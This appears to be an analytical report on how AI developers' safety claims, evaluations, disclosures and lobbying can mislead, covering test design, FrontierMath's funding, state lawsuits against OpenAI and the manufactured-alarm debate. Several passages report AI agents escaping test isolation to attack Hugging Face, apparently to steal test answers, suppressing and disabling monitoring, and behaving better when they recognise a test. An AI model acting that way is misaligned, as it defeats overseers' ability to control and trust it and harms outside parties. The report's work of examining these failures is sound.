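How safe Astra looked also depended on which risk was considered. In its announcement, OpenAI praised the model for "respecting task boundaries". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested something narrower. In September 2026 it found that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both statements can be true if Astra behaves well in ordinary work and worse in hacking exercises.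 Someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would not have known about the simulated attacks.

Astra's cyber scores varied just as much with the test. It scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that on real software and hardware the model succeeded on 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. OpenAI's previous cyber model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had succeeded on 14%, 15%, 17% and none. Irregular published all of these results, but a developer could truthfully report only that Astra failed every elite challenge, or only that its success rate on hard ones had more than doubled. Astra also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so a threshold that relied on those labels would not be very precise.

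OpenAI defines the Critical level in words rather than by a score. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many". Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level and was strengthening safeguards accordingly. A company that demanded proof of danger before acting could have used the same vague wording to reach the opposite conclusion.

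Developers can also change a threshold after setting it. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise overall risk. In May 2025, shortly before releasing the first model under its stricter security standard, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Both companies published their changes, and thresholds written for one generation of models do need updating for the next. But a change is easier to trust when the company makes it long before it knows which model the old rule would have held back.

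A test's result also depends on how many attempts the model gets and whether its safeguards are on. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once. Counting any success is a stricter way to look for danger than averaging across attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but a developer that allowed it only one attempt would usually see it fail. Developers also decide whether to leave safeguards on. Testers who want to know the most dangerous things a model can do switch them off, because otherwise they may mistake a refusal for an inability.

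Companies sometimes publish a model's system card late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a similar document, about three weeks later. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither case shows that the test results were bad. But journalists and customers form their view of a new model in its first few days, so a card published later can't inform that view.

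An accurate public statement can still leave out what a reader most needs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers.

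### When a model can recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Models can sometimes tell the two apart, and may behave better when they recognize a test. A model could do this without planning to deceive anyone, because it may have learned in training that certain kinds of situations call for caution.

Suppose one model in ten would misbehave in use, and a test catches 90% of such models without ever failing a good one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being bad. Now suppose that bad models recognise the test four times out of five and always behave well when they do. The test then catches only 18% of them, and a model that passes still has about an 8% chance of being bad, only slightly less than the 10% chance before testing.

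Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much, because inferring a low failure rate from passed tests assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and outside them. A failed test is still strong evidence of a problem, since a model that recognises tests would be expected to pass. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic or watch how the model behaves with real users, but the developer owns the records of that use.

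Scores can also be too high. Hugging Face said its investigation indicated that OpenAI's agents had broken in to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. If they had succeeded unnoticed, their score would have overstated how well they could solve the test's problems, although the theft would have been fairly good evidence that they could hack.

### Evaluators work on the developer's terms

Anyone can test a released model through the public service. But an evaluator generally needs the developer's agreement to examine a model before release or without its safeguards, or to inspect the systems that monitor it inside the company. The developer can then limit how much time the evaluator has, what data they get and what they may publish.

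Developers have sometimes been generous with access. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had substantial access to some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and spent three weeks attacking them. The exercise found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report (METR 2026). METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack was originally planned as two days on the company's premises. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because the data they first received were too limited. The extra visits count in OpenAI's favour, but OpenAI still decided how good the evidence would be.

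An evaluator that wants a developer to invite it back has a reason to avoid offending that developer, even if nobody mentions it. Assessment bodies depend on the same evidence. The United Nations (2026) describes the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI as independent of any government or company, but they still can't assess data that a developer keeps to itself.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented case of undisclosed developer funding involves FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI created to measure how well AI models could do advanced mathematics. OpenAI paid for it, but the public didn't know this until several weeks after the launch.

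Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3 on 20 December. OpenAI reported that the model scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for the best earlier models, and used the result in its marketing.

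*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper had not acknowledged the company. The post also said, according to The Decoder, that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems still didn't know about OpenAI's role after the o3 announcement. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, according to Fortune (2025). That explains why Epoch didn't tell the public, but not why it didn't tell the mathematicians, since Epoch later acknowledged that the agreement had allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor.

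For judging the score, OpenAI's access to the answers matters more than its funding. When Epoch explained the arrangement, it was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so nobody could have used the finished set to check o3's result in December. Having the answers is not evidence that OpenAI trained on them, and the score may have been entirely legitimate, but readers who didn't know about the arrangement had no reason to ask whether it had.

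Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It also kept working with OpenAI, which commissioned harder problems.

The FrontierMath case shows that a developer can fund a respected outside test, see most of the answers and control when the public learns of its role. It is not an example of manufactured reassurance, because FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety. Epoch held back 50 solutions, but in a safety test on the same terms the evaluator would have to withhold the questions too, because a developer that knows them can train its model to behave well on exactly those questions.

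### Allegations that OpenAI's assurances went beyond what it knew

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The states were Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that separate suits let each state use its own consumer fraud law (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026).

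Most of the allegations are about harm to users. The states say that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached people, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. They also allege that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT had been adequately tested for safety, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arkansas accuses the company of hiding safety risks and wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models, Stan reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026).

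OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It also offered to work with the states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and the Associated Press noted that all the alleged events might predate it. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. The watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

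Bird also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. She meant the quotation as an indictment, but it also slightly weakens the claim that OpenAI hid the existence of risk, because a company trying to persuade people that nothing will go wrong would be unlikely to say this.

Florida sued OpenAI in June. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state contrasts the company's description of safety as "core to our mission" with harms it attributes to ChatGPT, and objects that advertisements don't mention the chatbot's errors. Leaving a warning out of an advertisement is weaker evidence of deception than lying about testing. Florida's account of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, comes closer to alleging a false statement about testing. According to Fox Business'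 *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI evaluated the model for one week instead of the months it needed, so it could launch a day before Google released a new model. If dated warnings from OpenAI's safety staff emerge in the case, a court could compare them with what the company was telling customers that week.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, has the most detailed allegations about what OpenAI knew. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. Yet hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face reported the attack. The complaint alleges that the company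 had "ignored or missed" earlier signs of escape. Either could leave the public too confident, since missing the signs would mean that the monitoring OpenAI described didn't work. But only ignoring them would involve concealment, because OpenAI would then have known its assurances were wrong.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts had made a similar complaint in an August letter to OpenAI, writing that the company "failed to confirm" that its testing environment was in fact isolated.

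California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. This is the closest any of the suits comes to alleging selective disclosure in safety testing, but whether the disclosure was selective depends on what the other incidents were. OpenAI may have published the serious ones and left out trivial ones, or it may have been unable to finish investigating them all. California says the company refused to provide details of the full set, so the state may not know what was left out.

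*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. There is some support for this from AISI, which is not a developer but published an incident report on unauthorised agent behaviour during one of its own cyber evaluations. But Pusateri's reply does not address whether OpenAI's earlier assurances about monitoring and isolation were accurate.

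No trial has tested any of these claims. The attorneys general are parties with interests of their own, and they recently saw how much such cases can yield when Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers. A detailed complaint about misleading statements can still lose in court, as New York's suit against ExxonMobil did.

### Unfavourable findings that OpenAI published

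Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. It announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". On 26 August it published a report acknowledging that its experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised both Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the last two reports.

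OpenAI could hardly have kept the July attack secret, since Hugging Face already knew about it. The October finding is better evidence of candour because it concerned the company's internal systems, which outsiders could not easily have examined. A developer intent only on reassuring the public would have had little reason to publish it.

The Critical rating for Astra was also unfavourable, and outside testing partly supports it. Irregular found Astra stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three of its sets of cyber tests. These results confirm a sharp rise in ability, but not that Astra crossed OpenAI's threshold, and neither model solved an elite challenge. A high cyber rating also makes a product look powerful, so it is easier to admit than a finding that a model deceives its users.

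ExxonMobil's scientists also published accurate, unwelcome findings while the company's advertisements promoted doubt, so a developer's honest technical reports don't rule out misleading marketing. The comparison is limited because Exxon's papers reached small academic audiences, whereas OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack publicly and newspapers covered it widely.

Publishing bad news also carries legal risk. California cites OpenAI's October and November reports in its case against the company. A court might well consider that fair, since a company's own findings are good evidence of what it knew. But other developers' lawyers will have noticed, and where no law requires such reports, the easiest way to keep them from being used in court is to publish fewer of them.

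## Studies of AI industry influence, and the rival claim that alarm is manufactured

Developers also try to influence the rules for AI, and reporters can observe some of this without seeing a company's test records. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news stories to catalogue 27 "mechanisms" that can lead to regulatory capture, including lobbying, political donations, retaliation against whistleblowers, hype and playing down risks.

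### Twenty-seven mechanisms in 100 news articles

The researchers took 25 articles from a private forum where colleagues shared stories about AI regulation. They drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage around four events between late 2023 and early 2025: the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two team members labelled each article independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

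Birhane and colleagues recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms. Many concerned public messaging, and others concerned the law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17% of the articles and interpreted them contentiously in 14%. In 49 articles, the researchers also found an argument used to justify the companies' position.

| What the researchers found | Share of the 25 forum articles | Share of the 75 Reuters articles |
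|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| "Competitiveness" | 24% | 8% |

Every figure is higher in the forum sample, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose those stories for being about capture. The Reuters figures are a better guide, but they measure what journalists report rather than how often capture happens. Lobbying appears in only about two of the 75 Reuters stories, probably because companies lobby mostly in private, while a copyright dispute produces a public lawsuit and a headline. Other researchers have used interviews and freedom of information requests, which are better suited to finding private contacts.

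The labels are also less reliable than those in the study of ExxonMobil's advertisements, where the authors agreed on 89% of a sample. In this study, the two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Choosing from 27 labels is harder than choosing from a handful, and discussion corrected some plain mistakes, but a different pair might have reached a different count.

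Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes any law. Their universities' publicity was less careful. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* places all 100 articles around the four events and opens with the AI industry's similarity to tobacco, drug and oil companies. Some of that similarity arises because the researchers based their list partly on earlier studies of those industries.

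The most common arguments in the articles were about the national interest and the cost of regulation. A company can sincerely believe that a rule will slow innovation, and it may be right. The study is therefore better evidence of ordinary lobbying than of manufactured reassurance. The climate campaign used similar arguments in its advertisements about the price of petrol.

### Whether calls for evidence serve delay

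In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who co-founded a think tank on global catastrophic risks, argued that companies could use scepticism about superintelligence to protect their profits, much as the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had used manufactured doubt. He thought most of the scepticism at the time was honest. A companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, recommended preventing false claims from spreading, because they are hard to correct afterwards.

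In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) address a more respectable demand, that governments wait for good evidence before regulating AI. They argue that the existing evidence systematically leaves out some dangers. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory, and others produce no evidence until the first disaster.

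Their example of such a disaster is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in nine launches are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the record gave the engineers little statistical reason for comfort.

Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence. They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label. Their 15 proposals include registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection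 for whistleblowers.

Compulsory documentation would also prevent developers from leaving their findings unrecorded to avoid legal risk. Casper and colleagues quote advice from lawyers that engineers should be careful about putting dangers in writing, because a plaintiff may find the document later.

The historical part of their case is weaker. They print three unattributed calls for caution and invite readers to guess the subject. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from Fred Singer on climate in 1990, and one from members of Congress on a California AI bill in 2024. The wording is similar, but the strength of the evidence differed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1990 the IPCC could not yet attribute warming to humans, so Singer had better reason than the doctor to claim uncertainty, whether or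 not his advice to do nothing drastic was sound.

### The reply: costly rules need good evidence

The people Casper and colleagues criticise don't all agree. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted regulators to first establish what danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

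A good argument for their caution is that a rule made in ignorance may target the wrong danger and be hard to repeal. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may expose it to regulatory capture, particularly when the industry changes quickly and knows far more than its regulators.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) explains that compliance costs can also protect large companies from competition, because many of these costs are fixed. If a safety rule required $5 million a year in audits and staff, it would cost a developer with sales of $10 billion 0.05% of its revenue, and one with sales of $20 million 25%.

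The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group set its high standard only for highly committal policy, and it also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no particular role in these, but they accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. The remaining dispute is mainly about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", which is plausible for registration but less so for an independent risk assessment that might delay a release. Applying such rules only to very expensive models would spare most small companies.

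Casper and colleagues also found that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name any. Readers should have been told about these ties, though the ties don't show that the argument for a high standard is wrong.

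As with climate, it matters when someone calls for more evidence. In 2024 the members of Congress who opposed the California bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and no such casualties had occurred. Someone who said in late 2026 that loss of control was purely hypothetical would have to account for OpenAI's agents escaping a test and attacking Hugging Face.

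### Political money and pressure on critics

AI companies and their owners spend far more on politics than the Global Climate Coalition did, which spent $8.3 million over eight years. In August 2025, backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million in commitments to Leading the Future, a committee that campaigns in elections. The committee opposes separate state AI laws and wants a single national framework.

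Birhane and colleagues also list $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple in support of Donald Trump, and $250 million from Elon Musk to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. All of these donors had many interests besides AI. Meta has also spent millions of dollars on advertisements that present data centres as good for farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico.

Funding for warnings about AI deserves the same scrutiny as funding for reassurance. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. Many AI safety organisations depend on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given the field hundreds of millions of dollars. Its main funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. Birhane's laboratory receives grants from foundations including MacArthur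 and Luminate, and the paper discloses them.

OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it, including the AI policy group Encode, during Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's departure from its nonprofit mission. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a TechCrunch report from October 2025, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, justified the subpoenas by saying the company had found it suspicious that several groups opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. He wanted to know who was funding them and whether they had coordinated.

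*Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates* reports that NBC News counted seven recipients. OpenAI asked for their communications with Musk and with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which fits Kwon's explanation. It also asked Encode about its support for SB 53, a California AI safety bill whose connection to Musk's lawsuit is harder to see. Answering such a demand is expensive for a small group, even one with nothing to hide. The records requests to the National Academies' panel on event attribution imposed a similar burden.

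The evidence of covert campaigning is thinner. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block exports of advanced AI chips to China. The similarity may be a sign of coordination, but it isn't evidence of who, if anyone, sponsored the posts.

Opponents of AI face a comparable accusation. gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026), a blogger's paraphrase of the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, describes research that tested warnings on the public and found that those about warfare, the environment, jobs and child safety were persuasive, while the one about human extinction was not. The American Petroleum Institute's planners consulted similar survey results in 1998. Advocates can test messages honestly, to learn how to explain a real danger,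 but testing also gives them a reason to emphasise what persuades over what matters most.

### The claim that developers manufacture alarm

Some critics think AI companies gain more from fear than from reassurance. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. Cigarette companies responded to damaging findings by asking for more research. AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, instead warn that their products might one day end civilisation, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the developers can control what they have built.

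He supports this with a sequence of events. US and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

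This sequence is consistent with a strategy of distraction, but also with the simpler explanation that language models improved dramatically between 2021 and 2023, which gave people who had thought dangerous AI was far off reason to reconsider. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed a useful story than that they planned one in secret. He says the extinction warning that von der Leyen repeated came from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They did sign it, but a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published it. *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* describes the signatories as a coalition of experts, and they included academics who ran no AI company.

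Critics have suggested two other motives for AI companies to raise alarm. One is to promote their products, since a system powerful enough to destroy humanity should also be capable of routine business tasks. The other is to win rules that keep smaller rivals out. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this second motive in October 2025.

The companies' behaviour gives mixed support to the regulatory version of the accusation. In 2023 the chief executives of Google and OpenAI both asked for more regulation of AI. Yet *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* also reports that Google, Microsoft and others lobbied the European Union to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models instead of the companies that make them. Asking for regulation in general commits a company to little if it then opposes the particular rule that would bind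 it. Brockman's donation is even harder to reconcile with a plan to win strict laws through fear, because Leading the Future campaigns against many of the laws that such fear would encourage. Anthropic's $20 million is more consistent with the accusation, but it is equally consistent with sincere concern.

Critics can cite a survey that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises in support of the sales version. AI company leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the median expert on the panel. But a forecast isn't exaggerated just because it predicts faster progress than others do. The most cautious quarter of the experts gave a 30% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

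### Alexander's reply, and what the surveys asked

The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all these stories "clearly false". His first argument is that experts without company ties are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. According to Alexander, 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

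AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of participants and that all had published in leading AI conferences or journals. It also dates the survey to 2024, before the main events behind the recent warnings. In the previous year's survey, the share who gave an outcome that bad at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording. "Over half" is therefore close to what one would expect, but it is too near the halfway mark to support a strong conclusion.

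Critics also object to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the framing of an earlier round encouraged alarming answers. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by reporting that four versions of the question produced similar results. This makes it less likely that a quirk of wording caused the alarming answers, but every version still named the danger before asking about it.

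In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers a more open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers differed greatly from the public focus on extinction. In the same survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, write that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate.

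The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The first survey undermines the idea that companies invented the fear, while the second partly supports the complaint that extinction gets more attention than most researchers would give it.

Later evidence suggests that experts do not treat present and future dangers as competing concerns. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. If nothing changed, they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the threshold was far below extinction. With practical countermeasures, five risks still exceeded 10%, including inequality and environmental harm as well as dangerous capabilities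 and weapons. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

Alexander's second argument concerns Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who debated the risk of superintelligence with other worried people in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about the danger of an arms race between AI companies. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley told The New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money.

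This rules out the idea that Amodei made up the danger to promote Anthropic, but funding may since have gone more to people with such views. Even if every founder is sincere, industrial selection could work on founders as it does on scientists, with investors backing the worried ones if alarm helps to sell AI.

People who gave up money are better evidence on that point. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Alexander counts Hinton among the experts without a major company behind them, which was true only after he resigned. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, runs a $3 billion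 AI company and isn't worried. Money alone doesn't easily explain why he is calm when Amodei, who also runs an AI company, is afraid.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

A company's statements about danger could be manufactured doubt, manufactured reassurance, exaggerated alarm or sincere belief. Each explanation predicts different behaviour.

| What to observe | Manufactured doubt | Manufactured reassurance | Exaggerated alarm | Sincere belief |
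|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates of the danger | Higher than public ones | Higher than public ones, especially for its own products | Lower than public ones | About the same as public ones |
| Response to new test results | Calls each bad result inconclusive | Publishes mainly the good results | Publicises mainly the frightening results | Revises its view in either direction |
| Rules it lobbies for | None until someone proves harm | Rules that accept its own tests as proof | Rules that burden rivals more than itself | Rules that match its stated fears, even at its own expense |
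| What former staff say | The harm was clearer than the company admitted | The product was less safe than the company said | The danger was smaller than the company said | Much the same as before they left |

Companies' private risk estimates would be the most informative evidence, as they were for Exxon, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to get. Testimony from former staff is easier to find, and those Alexander names say the danger is at least as great as their old employers admitted. This counts against the claim that the alarm is exaggerated. But people who left because the warnings seemed overblown would have less reason to tell a journalist, so worried former staff are probably overrepresented in the public testimony.

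One company can also promote both alarm and reassurance. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes a cynical reading in which industry leaders stress how dangerous and difficult AI is so that regulators will rely on them for guidance. The public might then conclude that the right people have everything under control, so alarm about the technology would help to manufacture reassurance about the developer. A test for this is to compare what a company claims about AI in general with what it claims about the model it is selling.

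Doubt and alarm can coexist. Kayser-Bril notes that Meta and YouTube argued in court in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction, while other technology executives were warning of catastrophe. These were different companies with different products, so the contrast doesn't prove a joint strategy.

### Where the climate comparison breaks down

ExxonMobil's scientists were a small part of climate research, and most of the scientists who established the human role in warming had no stake in oil. AI companies, by contrast, employ many of the leading experts on advanced models. A reader who discounted all company employees would miss much of what is known about these models, including many of the warnings.

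Those warnings are public, and some come from senior staff. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher sees a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the next ten years. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high". Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according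 to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

The climate campaign has no real counterpart to this, since the Global Climate Coalition cut its own expert's criticism of the contrarian theories. The government's role also differs. Oil companies lobbied Washington against limits that many officials wanted. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI companies asking for a slowdown while the Trump administration refuses, on the grounds that China would not pause. Companies give up nothing by making a request that the government is sure to reject, so the request is weaker evidence of their intentions than a sacrifice of their own would be. OpenAI did pause parts of its development, but it did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when it had an incident to investigate.

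AI also lacks the settled body of findings that made climate doubt recognisable as manufactured. When Patrick Michaels disputed the human role in warming, readers could compare his view with the IPCC's. To assess LeCun's arguments against the danger of extinction, they have only surveys in which experts disagree widely about an event that has never happened. Those surveys cannot show that LeCun's confidence or Amodei's fear is manufactured, though either might prove mistaken.

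Manufactured reassurance is harder to sustain when insiders speak openly, because a company's own staff may contradict it if it overstates its safety. Whether they can do so depends partly on their contracts. Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI because he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, but a colleague who needed the money might have signed and said nothing.

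## Experiments on auditor pay and disclosure of conflicts

An outside auditor can have as much reason to keep quiet as a former employee, because a company can decline to rehire an auditor who reports bad news. Researchers have tested two remedies in controlled experiments. One is to stop the company from choosing and paying its auditor. The other is to leave that arrangement in place but tell the audience about the conflict of interest.

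### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. Each factory originally chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that this system produced unreliable information, even though the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

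Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. Their trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
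- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

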